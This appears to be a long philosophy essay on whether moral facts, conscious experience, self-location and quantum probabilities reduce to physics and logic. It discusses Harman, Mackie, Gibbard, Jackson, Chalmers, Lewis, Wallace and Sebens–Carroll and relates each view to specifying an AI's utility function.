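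It is also hard to see how anyone could know about irreducible moral facts. The philosopher Gilbert Harman compared them with protons. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", a proton helps explain the thought. But upbringing and psychology seem to explain moral beliefs without help from moral facts. If those facts have no effects, our beliefs would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. It is equally unclear how the word "right" could refer to a property that neither causal links nor axioms pick out.

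Non-naturalists reply that Harman's own principle, that we should believe only in what the best explanations require, contains the normative words "should" and "best". A reductionist therefore has to reduce justified belief as well as right action, and the project is incomplete until someone does both.

### A new open question

Williamson (2025), in *Good as usual*, defends moral facts by arguing that values are much like other features of reality and that people can know them in similar ways. He thinks almost any predicate picks out a property, so it takes very little for "good" to refer to something independent of our minds. He doesn't try to reduce goodness to anything else. His defense has drawn an objection that resembles Moore's open question.

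Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that moral facts are this easy to come by but denies that knowing them settles what to do. Suppose you know that you ought to kill one person to save five. You also know that you ought\* not to kill the one, where ought\* is a slightly different property. You still have to decide whether to do what you ought or what you ought\*. It doesn't help that you ought to do what you ought, because you also ought\* to do what you ought\*.

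This is a problem for Parfit and Enoch as much as for Yudkowsky. If there is an irreducible property of being what we ought to do, there may be an irreducible ought\* as well. Clarke-Doane says that even if there isn't, we could still ask whether to be guided by the one property that exists. The gap that led people to want a third kind of fact, beyond physical and logical ones, would therefore remain.

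Yudkowsky could reply that nobody chooses between R and C from a neutral position. A person who asks which to follow already cares about some things, and if their brain computes R, they will choose R. This explains their choice, but the choice is correct only by the standard of R itself. Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need to consult moral facts. To decide to save a drowning child, you need to know that the child is drowning and that you can help, but not that helping would be good.

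### What if there are no moral facts?

J. L. Mackie agreed with non-naturalists about what moral claims mean, but he denied that any facts make them true, a position called the error theory. He thought that a real moral fact would have to motivate anyone who recognized it, and that nothing else in the world has that power. He concluded that "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is right" are both false.

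One reply to Mackie is that some people judge that an act is wrong and don't care, so perhaps moral claims never implied that everyone who accepts them will have a motive to act. Even if ordinary speakers do assume this, they might drop the assumption and keep the word "wrong", as they kept "atom" after learning that atoms can be split.

If Mackie's error theory is right, there are no positive moral truths to express in physics and logic, so the theory poses no problem for RobbBB's version of the thesis, which covers only truths. It does pose a problem for Esar's reading, which also covers meaningful falsehoods. "Stealing is wrong" would be such a falsehood, and like "there are non-physical ghosts," it would have no physical or logical translation. Error theory would also matter to someone designing an agent, because a utility function that counted only Mackie's objective goodness would score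 every outcome zero and leave the agent with no preferences.

### What if moral sentences don't describe anything?

Expressivists think moral sentences mainly express attitudes rather than describe the world. In the simplest version, which A. J. Ayer defended in the 1930s, "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing. This easily explains Moore's open question, since you can agree that something is pleasant without having decided whether to approve of it.

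The simple version has trouble when a moral claim is part of a longer sentence. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, then paying people to lie is wrong" may not disapprove of either. Allan Gibbard's solution is to treat a sentence as ruling out combinations of a possible world and a plan for what to do in it. Suppose a drug may or may not be safe, and a doctor is considering two plans: giving the drug only if it is safe, or never giving it.

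| World and plan | "The drug is safe" | "If it is safe, you ought to give it" | "You ought to give it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe; give it only if safe | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safe; never give it | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Unsafe; give it only if safe | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Unsafe; never give it | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |

Only the combination of a safe drug and a plan to give it if safe is consistent with both "the drug is safe" and "if it is safe, you ought to give it." That combination is also consistent with "you ought to give it", so the conclusion follows, as it should.

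Gibbard's combinations resemble mixed reference, since a plan is a function from situations to actions. But Yudkowsky thinks the word "ought" already refers to one function, while Gibbard thinks a speaker who says "ought" is adopting a plan, and that no fact makes that plan the correct one. Clarke-Doane thinks this is why expressivists escape the new open question. For them, asking what you ought to do is the same as asking what to do, so making a decision answers the question.

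Expressivism is compatible with the thesis as a claim about what is real, because it adds no facts to those of physics and logic. It does mean that the thesis can't cover "everything meaningful", but commands such as "shut the door" already require that limit, because they have meaning without being true or false. If expressivism is right, someone writing a utility function still has to choose how to rank outcomes, and no moral fact can settle the choice.

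### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, ran its most recent survey in 2020. In its *Survey Results*, 62 percent of respondents accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26 percent toward anti-realism. About 69 percent thought that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false, and 21 percent thought they are not.

| Position | Share | Is it compatible with the thesis? |
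|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | Yes, if moral properties have an effective description |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | No |
| Constructivism (moral truths depend on what people would accept under some procedure) | 20.8% | Yes, if the procedure has a description without moral words |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | Yes, as a claim about what is real |
| Error theory | 5.3% | Yes, if the thesis covers only truths |

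About a quarter of these philosophers therefore favor a view that contradicts the thesis. The figure for naturalist realism probably overstates support for reduction, because some naturalists, including Nicholas Sturgeon, believe that moral properties are natural but irreducible.

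## Is conscious experience a third kind of fact?

A utility function that counts only pleasure and suffering can avoid disputes about moral words, but it still needs h, the function from physical states to amounts of happiness. People who consider qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurtfulness of a burn) fundamental believe that experience is a third kind of fact. If they are right, physics and logic cannot define h.

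### Mary sees red

Frank Jackson, who later defended moral functionalism, published the knowledge argument in 1982. In his thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about color vision from books and screens, and can work out whatever follows from those facts. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about color vision.
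2. When she sees the tomato, she learns something, namely what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact.
4. It is not one of the facts she already knew.
5. Therefore, some facts about color vision are not physical.

Since Mary can draw every logical conclusion, the new fact would not be a mixture of physics and logic either.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow reject step 3. They think Mary gains the ability to recognize, remember and imagine red. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle also gains an ability that no textbook provides, without learning a new fact about bicycles. One objection is that people can see many more shades than they can remember. While Mary looks at one exact shade, she seems to know what it is like, even if she couldn't pick it out from similar shades a minute later.

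The phenomenal-concept reply rejects step 4. A phenomenal concept is a way of thinking about an experience that people acquire by having that experience, as in "this feeling". Mary already knew about the brain state involved in seeing red, and seeing red gives her a new way to think about it. Similarly, someone who knows that a glass contains H₂O may still learn that it contains water.

Daniel Dennett rejects step 2. If Mary knew everything physical, she would know how her brain would react to each color, so nobody could fool her with a blue banana. He thinks the story is persuasive only because we imagine her knowing a great deal instead of everything. Jackson eventually abandoned the argument.

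### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. It complains of headaches but feels nothing. *Describing zombies* quotes the argument Chalmers built on this idea in 1996, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) spell out the step from conceiving of zombies to their being possible. Together they give:

1. People have conscious experiences.
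2. A world physically identical to ours but without experiences is conceivable.
3. If such a world is conceivable, it is possible.
4. If it is possible, experience is something over and above the physical facts.
5. Therefore, experience is not physical.

Calling zombies "possible" means that there could have been a world with the same particles and physical laws but no experience, even if our laws of nature rule zombies out.

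| Reply | Knowledge argument | Zombie argument |
|---|---|---|
| Mary gains only abilities | Rejects step 3 | Rejects step 2, in Lewis's version |
| Mary gains a phenomenal concept | Rejects step 4 | Rejects step 3 |
| Zombies are not coherently conceivable | Rejects step 2 | Rejects step 2 |
| Illusionism: qualia do not exist | Rejects step 2 | Rejects step 1 |

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 37 percent of respondents thought zombies were conceivable but not possible, 24 percent thought they were possible, and 16 percent thought they were inconceivable. About 52 percent favored physicalism about the mind and 32 percent rejected it. Yet 62 percent agreed that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why brain activity comes with experience.

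Those who reject step 3 often compare experience with water. *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem* states the basic objection that a situation can be conceptually possible without being metaphysically possible. People could once conceive of water without H₂O, though there could be no such thing. Chalmers answers that someone who knew all the physical facts could no longer conceive of it, because they would know that H₂O fills our lakes and falls as our rain, and could work out that it is water. But he thinks someone who knew everything about the brain could still conceive of zombies.

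If he is right, physicalists who reject step 3 have to accept that brain states and experiences are necessarily linked in a way nobody could deduce. RobbBB's derivation version of the thesis would then be false, because it requires every truth to follow from physics, logic and the meanings of words. Experience could still be physical, and "pain" could still refer to a brain state.

Physicalists hope to explain in physical terms why people have phenomenal concepts and therefore find an explanatory gap. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* calls this "the next best thing" to a physical explanation of consciousness. Chalmers replies with a dilemma about the feature of our concepts that is meant to explain the gap. If zombies could lack this feature, physics does not explain it. If they would have it, it does not explain how we know about our experiences, because zombies have no such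 knowledge. A physicalist can accept that a physical duplicate of a person would have the feature but deny that it would be a zombie.

### What can we learn from imagining something?

Yudkowsky attacks step 2. In the comments on *Mixed Reference*, he says that feeling able to conceive of zombies is direct evidence only about "which English sentences human brains can affirm." A philosopher needs a further argument to show that zombies are coherent.

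His 2008 essay *Zombies! Zombies?* compares the problem to checking a list of logical conditions. Suppose there are 100 statements, each true or false, connected by many simple rules. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations of true and false. Each rule may look harmless on its own even if every combination breaks at least one of them. Failing to notice a contradiction therefore doesn't show that there is none.

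The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that philosophers already call the weaker condition "apparent" conceivability, and that Yudkowsky had not found a contradiction in the zombie world. In *Zombie Responses*, Yudkowsky answers that the two conditions differ enough to deserve different words. Chappell's point is fair, but the zombie argument requires that even a perfect reasoner would find no contradiction in the zombie world, not just that none is known.

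Chalmers (2003) offers a further argument in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*. He argues that physics describes only structure and dynamics, or how things are arranged and how they change, and that we can deduce only more structure and dynamics from such descriptions. Biologists could explain reproduction physically because it consists of structure and dynamics, but Chalmers thinks that what it is like to see red is something more. This argument is better than an appeal to imagination alone, but it relies on the premise that experience is more than structure and dynamics, which many reductionists deny.

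### Why would a zombie talk about consciousness?

When you attend to your own awareness, you may think "I am aware that I am aware", and you can say so aloud. This suggests to Yudkowsky that awareness has effects, including movements of the lips. But a zombie, physically identical to you but without conscious experience, would say the same words. When a philosopher types "zombie", a chain of causes runs back from the fingers through the nerves to whatever in the brain produced the thought. If every cause in the chain is physical, the philosopher's zombie twin types the word for the same reasons, and experience plays no part in causing this talk, even though it appears to be the cause.

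Chalmers had noticed this himself. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers imagines his zombie twin writing "chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness." Since the twin's claims have an explanation that does not involve consciousness, so do Chalmers's own. Yudkowsky thinks this should have persuaded Chalmers to give up epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects. That view requires experiences, a separate physical reason why people talk about them, and a lucky match between the two. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI found a part of itself that recorded beliefs whether or not they were true, it would treat that part as a bug.

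Chalmers answers in his book that having an experience justifies believing in it, even without a causal link between the two. He has a red experience and his twin does not, so only he is justified in believing he has one. He grants that his brain may not be justified, but he thinks there is more to him than his brain. Yudkowsky replies that Chalmers's brain also produced this defense, as did his twin's brain.

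Chappell argued that the match between what we say about our experience and what we feel is no miracle if laws of nature connect the two. But under other laws, people could have been in agony while saying exactly the same cheerful things. The laws make the match reliable, but they don't explain why we should have believed in it.

Chalmers also responded in the comments. He believes that zombies are possible but does not endorse epiphenomenalism. In his view, the zombie argument leaves three options:

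- Epiphenomenalism, on which experience has no physical effects.
- Interactionism, on which experience is not physical but affects matter.
- Russellian monism, on which physics describes what matter does, and experience (or something from which it arises) is part of what matter is in itself.

Yudkowsky answered that if experience moves atoms, a world without it lacks some of the causes of people's behavior, and its zombies would write about consciousness for no reason. He concluded that zombies are possible only if experience has no effects. An interactionist could reply that a world where atoms move for no reason is strange but possible. But if interactionism is true, physicists should find matter in brains moving in ways that ordinary physical forces cannot explain, and nobody has found this.

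Yudkowsky found monism harder to assess. It gives experience a role, because experience helps make up the things that act as causes. But if matter with a different inner nature could obey the same equations, people made of it would still say they were conscious. So his argument has some force against monism too, though less than against epiphenomenalism.

Other critics also argue that zombies are incoherent because the idea implies that conscious experience has no effects. *Zapping the Zombies* points out that many philosophers think earlier arguments by Gilbert Ryle and Dennett put too much weight on behavior and too little on what happens inside the organism. Robert Kirk, who wrote about zombies in the 1970s and later rejected the idea, argued that if experiences had no effects, nobody could notice, remember or compare them.

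### Are qualia an illusion?

If physical causes fully explain why people believe in qualia, perhaps qualia do not exist. Illusionists think the brain tracks its own states using a simplified model, which represents pain or redness as something private and indescribable. In their view, no brain state really has such a quality, just as nobody floats when a magician makes an assistant appear to levitate.

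Frankish's *Consciousness* discusses the "Cartesian theatre", Dennett's name for the mistaken idea that experiences appear before an inner audience somewhere in the brain. The website Reducing Suffering describes a similar objection to asking how neurons "give rise" to qualia, a question that treats consciousness as something more than what brains do.

A common objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience, so if you seem to be in pain, you are in pain. Illusionists answer that "seem" here means only that the brain represents something. A broken fuel gauge can represent a full tank without experiencing anything. This answer is consistent, but few philosophers find it convincing. In the PhilPapers survey, less than 5 percent of respondents favored eliminativism, the option nearest to illusionism.

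Illusionism would remove a major obstacle to the thesis, since there would be no facts about qualia to express. But a utility function that counted only nonphysical pain would then have nothing to count. Its designer would have to count the physical process that people call pain, which illusionists agree is real. In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky takes the less drastic view that consciousness will probably turn out to be something that happens within physics. He thinks we would learn what it is by finding out exactly why people talk about it.

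### Chalmers's list of basic truths

Chalmers has his own version of the claim that everything follows from a short list of basic facts, and it is the closest rival to the thesis. He published it as *Constructing the World* in October 2012, two months before *Mixed Reference*. In *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, he defines a sentence S as a priori scrutable from a class of sentences C if someone could know, independently of experience, that if the relevant sentences in C are true, so is S. Polger, reviewing the book, describes the four items in Chalmers's main list:

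| Item | What it covers | Does it go beyond physics and logic? |
|---|---|---|
| P | The truths of fundamental physics | No |
| Q | The truths about qualia | Yes, if Chalmers is right about zombies |
| T | "That is all" | No, if RobbBB is right that this is a physical fact |
| I | Where and when the speaker is | Apparently, since an impersonal description of the world omits it |

For every truth M, Chalmers claims that this conditional is a priori:

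(P and Q and T and I) → M

Logic and mathematics need no item of their own, because he thinks an ideal reasoner can work them out without evidence. If we remove Q and I, the claim is very close to RobbBB's derivation version. (Self-location raises separate problems.)

He also requires the list to be compact, which excludes tricks such as encoding every truth in the digits of a single number. This serves part of the same purpose as Yudkowsky's requirement that descriptions be effective, but it is less strict, because Chalmers's ideal reasoner has unlimited powers. A truth can therefore be scrutable even if no computer program could derive it.

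Leuenberger (2017), in *Scrutability and the Problem of Cross-Family Quantification*, identifies a logical gap in Chalmers's strategy. Being able to deduce each family of truths may not guarantee being able to deduce sentences that combine them. For example, in a world with two exactly similar spheres, you could deduce that one sphere has a certain property and that one sphere has a second property, but not whether the same sphere has both. Leuenberger considers avoiding the problem by assuming that the world lacks certain symmetries. Yudkowsky's project is safer here if it provides a function for each concept, because anyone could apply both functions to the same sphere.

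### Does a rock run every program?

Functionalism is the view that experience depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. It was the most popular theory of consciousness in the PhilPapers survey, with 33 percent to dualism's 22 percent. In its computational form, being in pain means running a certain kind of program. This would suit the thesis very well, because logic would define the program and physical facts would determine whether a brain runs it. "She is in pain" would then be a mixed reference, like "the product is six".

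The difficulty is saying which programs a physical object runs. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for what follows each one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument using a machine that alternates between states A and B:

1. Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Changing radiation from its surroundings affects it constantly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
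2. Divide the time into seven minutes, and let s₁ to s₇ be the sets of physical states that the rock passes through in each.
3. Define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

The same method can match the rock to any other automaton. So if running the right automaton is enough to have an experience, the rock feels both pain and ecstasy.

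Chalmers replies that to run a program, the rock must do more than match one sequence of states. State a would have to lead to state b even if the rock's surroundings had been slightly different. The rock must also satisfy the rules that the program doesn't use on that run. If the program includes "C leads to D", the rock needs a state corresponding to C that would lead to D. Whether an object runs a program therefore depends on its causal model as well as its history.

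He admits this does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of states that can be matched with parts of the program not yet covered. The rock then satisfies the stricter definition for every automaton that takes no input. Adding inputs helps, but not enough. A device that has a dial, records its inputs and always outputs 0 would still count as running a program that tests whether numbers are prime but outputs 0 regardless of the answer.

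Chalmers responds by describing the machine's state as a combination of many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. A program with 100 on-off parts has about 10³⁰ combinations, and each must lead to the correct next one. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex program. The reply shows that "this object runs that program" can be a claim with strict physical requirements, but it doesn't show that running a program produces experience.

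### Can unused circuits make a difference to pain?

Critics doubt that experience could depend on what a system would have done. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues for a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a limited time any open system can reproduce the sequence of states a program goes through on one input. If the unused circuits were removed one by one from a robot in pain, its actual activity would stay the same, but it would gradually stop running the original program. It seems odd that its pain should disappear as a result. Chalmers answers that a wind-up toy or a videotape could reproduce the states of his life without being a mind. That is a good reason to think that intelligence requires unused abilities, but it is less clear that it shows the same for a moment of pain.

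The same object can also run more than one program. Suppose a circuit's output is high only when both inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if "high" means 1, but "or" if "high" means 0. Shagrir argues that similar cases allow one physical system to implement programs belonging to different minds, even on Chalmers's account. This would make h hard to define, because we would need to know how many minds to count in a single brain.

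*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* appeals to the difficulty of the computation. Someone could match the steps of any program to the integers 1, 2, 3, and so on, but they would have to do the computation first to make the list. In a genuine interpretation, the object should do most of the computation. This excludes the rock, though someone still has to decide how much of it the interpretation may do. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a formal test of which computations are running.

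Even an exact test would not refute the zombie argument, since Chalmers can conceive of any program running without experience. But he also believes that the right organization produces experience as a matter of natural law, a view that *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality* calls "nonreductive functionalism". To support it, he imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If experience faded, the person would still insist that they saw bright red while seeing only dull pink, which Chalmers finds implausible. If a natural law does link organization to experience, a programmer could use it to calculate happiness from physical states in our universe even if the thesis is false.

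### Programs that describe experiences

Recent work on AI has made functionalism a practical question. Global workspace theory links consciousness to a system in which specialized processes work largely in isolation but share some information widely. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that it does not. Even if this sharing accompanies every human experience, it may not be enough for experience in a machine.

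AI systems' reports of experience are also hard to interpret. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes a 2025 study in which Cameron Berg and colleagues prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own processing. The prompts didn't mention consciousness, but the models began to describe present-moment experience in the first person. The reports became stronger when researchers suppressed deception.

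Yudkowsky anticipated part of the difficulty in 2008. He imagined an AI trained on a thousand amateurs' conversations about consciousness, and thought its remarks would imitate theirs. Language models learn from far more human writing. Suppressing deception may make a model's report more sincere, but it does not show whether the report comes from an experience or from the training text.

According to *Digital minds in 2025*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that there was "zero evidence" of consciousness in current AI. The philosopher Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barriers to building conscious systems in the near future. These claims are compatible, since Suleyman's is about existing systems and Long's is about future ones. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 3 percent of respondents thought some AI systems of the time were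 conscious, and 39 percent thought some future ones would be.

### Is pain's badness part of the experience?

Some philosophers, including Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, believe that pain's badness is part of how it feels. On this view, a severe burn feels bad without the person having to judge the sensation to be bad. If this is right, a complete reduction of pain would also reduce one kind of badness, but if pain is irreducible, so is its badness.

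Doctors have described patients who, after brain damage or while taking morphine, say they still feel pain but do not mind it. This suggests that a person can have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. Defenders of the view can say that the unpleasantness is the bad part. But unpleasantness seems easier to explain functionally than the sensation does, because it involves attention, learning and an urge to make the pain stop.

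People in agony seem certain that their pain is bad, but a zombie would sound just as certain. Animals that treated injuries as urgent were more likely to survive, so we would expect evolution to produce this conviction whether or not badness is an extra property. The strength of the conviction is therefore poor evidence that badness is anything beyond the functional state, though the conviction could still be true.

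Even if Rawlette is right, Clippy could feel a burn, know how bad it is, and keep making paperclips without trying to prevent anyone else from being burned.

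## Can self-location and degrees of reality be reduced?

Someone who cares only about their own happiness needs a function that measures all the happiness in a universe, but also needs to know which of its inhabitants they are. Chalmers listed this information as a separate item among his basic truths. *Mixed Reference* counts two related puzzles as unfinished reductions: why some branches of a quantum universe seem more real than others, and what you should expect to experience if copies of you exist.

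### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and the trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess."

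Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" in this explanation. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognizing himself, he would have believed that the man he saw was making a mess, but he would have sped up to catch him instead of stopping. "Now" is just as hard to replace. A professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

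One response is that "I am making a mess" expresses a private fact that only Perry can state. This would be awkward for the thesis, since a description in physics and logic is available to everyone. Perry instead distinguishes the state a believer is in from what the person believes. All the shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" share a state that leads each to check their own cart, but each believes something about a different person. This suits the thesis well, because the shared state is presumably a physical state of the brain, and each belief is about an ordinary fact involving a person and some sugar.

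*The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) questions whether words like "I" and "now" have this special connection with action. It argues that the relations people must take into account when they act are generally not the relations between such words and what they refer to. To pick up a cup, for example, you have to allow for its distance from your hand, which you can do without thinking about who you are. But an agent that plans for its future still has to know which future is its own.

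### Two gods in one world

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If this is possible, someone can know a complete description of the world without knowing where in it they are.

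A critic might say that the gods don't quite know which world they are in, because another world is exactly like theirs except that they have traded places. Lewis answers that learning which of these two worlds is theirs would not help, because each god would still not know which of the two mountains in it was his.

Suppose the god with the manna has 10 units of happiness and the god with the thunderbolts has 2. A god who cares about both equally can evaluate this world from the physical facts alone, because the total is 12 whichever god he is. For a selfish god, the world is worth either 10 or 2, and the physical facts don't determine which. His utility function needs a second input:

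U(s, i) = the happiness of i in s

Here, s is a state of the universe and i is one of its inhabitants. Philosophers call a world together with a chosen inhabitant a centered world. W. V. Quine had considered a similar idea for a cat running from a dog and wanting to get onto a roof. In a world with many similar cats, one may be on a roof while another is in a dog's jaws, so the cat would both want and fear that world. Quine therefore paired each world with a point inside one of the cats.

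Lewis found that decision theory hardly changes if we assign probabilities and utilities to centered worlds instead of worlds. Suppose a man with amnesia is lost in a library. He knows that he is either at Stanford, where the way out is downstairs, or at Harvard, where it is upstairs, and that another man with amnesia is lost in the other library. If both men go down, only the man at Stanford escapes. He is indifferent to that world as such, but he wants to be the man who escapes. If he is 70 percent sure that he is at Stanford, he should go down.

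Whether this is a reduction depends on whether the center is a further fact about the universe, and it does not seem to be one. When a god says "I live on the tallest mountain", the sentence is true if that god lives there, and no two universes differ only in which god is "me". Lewis compares an impersonal description to a map without a dot marking where the map is, which is incomplete but does not misrepresent the countryside. Centering therefore adds an input to the utility function without adding a third kind of fact. The derivation version of the thesis needs a small restriction, because neither god can deduce "I live on the tallest mountain" from the impersonal facts.

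A programmer could supply the center by letting an AI's "me" refer to whatever machine is running it, which causal links would pick out. If two machines run identical copies of the AI, each still refers to itself, but neither knows which machine that is. Centered worlds give the copies something to be uncertain about, but they don't determine how probable each answer is. (Nor do they explain where the man in the library got his 70 percent.)

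### Branches of 0.9 and 0.1

Quantum mechanics has its own rule for probabilities. Physicists describe a system with a wave function, which assigns each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared size of its amplitude. For example, Alice might measure the spin of a particle in this state:

√0.9 × (up) + √0.1 × (down)

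She has a 90 percent chance of getting "up" and a 10 percent chance of getting "down".

In the many-worlds theory, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wave function always follows the deterministic Schrödinger equation. After the measurement, Alice gets "up" in one branch and "down" in another, and the two branches have almost no further effect on each other. Since both results are certain to occur, it is unclear what could have a probability of 90 percent.

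Simply counting the branches would give each result a probability of one half. We can compare this with the Born rule, and with a rule that uses the amplitudes without squaring them, by supposing that Alice measures ten such particles:

| Rule | Probability of "up" | Probability of nine or ten "ups" in ten measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Count branches | 50% | 1% |
| Use amplitudes | 75% | 24% |
| Use squared amplitudes (Born rule) | 90% | 74% |

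Experiments agree with the Born rule, so if every branch exists, one might say that the "up" branch is nine times as real as the "down" branch. Yudkowsky mockingly calls this degree of reality "magical-reality-fluid". A basic law could state how much of it each branch has, but he objects that such a law would be a third ingredient besides physics and logic. He also complains that the law could just as easily have raised amplitudes to the power 1.99999 instead of 2.

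The exponent is less arbitrary than that suggests. Suppose the "up" branch later splits into two equal branches. Their squared amplitudes are 0.45 each, which still add up to 0.9. Without squaring, an amplitude of about 0.95 becomes two of about 0.67, which add up to 1.34, so the measure of "up" would grow just because its branch had split. Two is the only exponent that keeps the total the same. But the calculation does not explain why Alice should expect to find herself in branches with large squared amplitudes.

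### Deriving the Born rule from preferences

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that the Born rule follows from principles of rational choice. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed this into a full proof. It concerns how an agent should bet, so the agent does not have to be uncertain about anything. If we call a branch's squared amplitude its weight, the argument for Alice's particle goes roughly like this:

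1. Suppose two branches have equal weight and Alice will receive a prize in one of them. She should not care which one. If she erases the record of the measurement, both arrangements leave the world in the same physical state.
2. She should not care about branching as such. If a branch splits and she keeps the prize in both parts, she has gained and lost nothing.
3. She can therefore treat the 0.9 branch as nine branches of weight 0.1. Together with the "down" branch, that makes ten equal branches.
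4. A prize for "up" gives her the prize in nine of the ten, so she should value it as she would a 90 percent chance of winning.

Someone who counts branches violates these principles. Suppose two branches have equal weight and Alice wins a prize in one. Someone counting branches would value the bet at half the prize. If Alice then makes a pointless second measurement that splits the winning branch in two, she wins in two of three branches, so they would value the bet at two thirds of the prize. Yet the winner has no reason to want the second measurement. Wallace adds that there is no definite number of branches, because the number depends on how finely physicists choose to divide the wave function.

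Critics have attacked both the proof and its premises. Wallace, in *Everettian Rationality*, replies that a flaw other physicists found in Deutsch's proof disappears if we assume the many-worlds theory from the start. David Albert jokingly proposed that Alice should care more about branches where she is fatter, because there is more of her in them. Wallace answers that she would then want her future selves to gain weight in the good branches and diet in the bad ones, though they would not want to do either. He thinks an agent in constant conflict with its future selves could not act, since branching happens trillions of times a second.

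But rational people can end up in conflict with their future selves. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil learns that somebody on Earth has made an exact duplicate of him and his moon base, and he can no longer tell whether he is the original. Suppose he accepts a bet before the duplication that pays the original $100 and costs the duplicate $300. Afterward, thinking he is equally likely to be either, he accepts a fair bet that pays the duplicate $200 and costs the original $200. The original and the duplicate each lose $100 overall, though both bets seemed reasonable when he made them. This suggests that Wallace's consistency requirement is too strict as a general rule, even if it is sensible for agents who branch all the time.

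The proof also derives the Born rule from claims about what is rational. If it succeeds, nobody needs a basic law about degrees of reality, but the project still has to reduce rationality to physics and logic.

### Deriving it from self-location

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, look for something Alice could be uncertain about. The branches separate in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while her brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought, so for a moment there are two identical Alices in different branches. Like Lewis's gods, each could know everything about the universe without knowing which one she is.

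Their main premise is that Alice's probabilities for a detector's result should not depend on changes elsewhere. This counts against branch counting. Suppose a measurement of Alice's particle has produced two equal branches, and Bob then measures another particle in the "up" branch only. There are now three branches, so branch counting lowers the probability that Alice's result was "down" from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing has happened to Alice or her detector.

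To derive equal probabilities for equal branches, they add a second display that shows a heart or a diamond. In setup 1, the heart appears with "up" and the diamond with "down". In setup 2, the symbols are swapped.

1. "Down" has the same probability in both setups, because Alice and the first display are in the same state in both.
2. The heart also has the same probability in both setups, because Alice and the second display are in the same state in both.
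3. The heart accompanies "up" in setup 1 and "down" in setup 2.
4. So in setup 1, "up" is as probable as the heart, which is as probable as "down" in setup 2, which is as probable as "down" in setup 1. Each must have a probability of one half.

Unequal branches require the same method as before. Alice can treat the 0.9 branch as nine equal parts, which gives "up" a probability of 90 percent.

The main objection is that this is circular. Physicists use a mathematical object called a reduced density matrix to describe Alice and one display without the rest of the universe. They usually justify it by the fact that it gives the correct probabilities for measurements, which come from the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll justify it differently. The matrix determines how a part of the universe will change while it is isolated, and the matrices for all the parts, together with the connections between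 them, determine the state of the whole. Neither condition involves probability. This is a reasonable reply, though they admit they have not shown that only the reduced density matrix could meet these conditions.

The charge can also concern the branches themselves. Branches never separate perfectly, and critics ask what justifies ignoring the small terms that still connect them, unless small amplitudes already mean small probabilities. Sebens and Carroll answer that explaining how separate worlds emerge is a different task, but they assume it can be done, which leaves a gap in the reduction.

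Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, doubts that there are two Alices before she looks. The same wave function can be written in two ways:

(Alice) × (up + down) = (Alice) × (up) + (Alice) × (down)

"Alice" appears once on the left side of the equation and twice on the right, but the two sides are equal. Kent thinks it is simpler to say that there is one Alice, who has not yet interacted with the result. He also asks how she can be uncertain which branch she is in if physicists divide the wave function into branches for their own convenience. Sebens and Carroll had accepted that this division is partly subjective. They argue that Alice may distinguish the two copies because they will soon develop differently.

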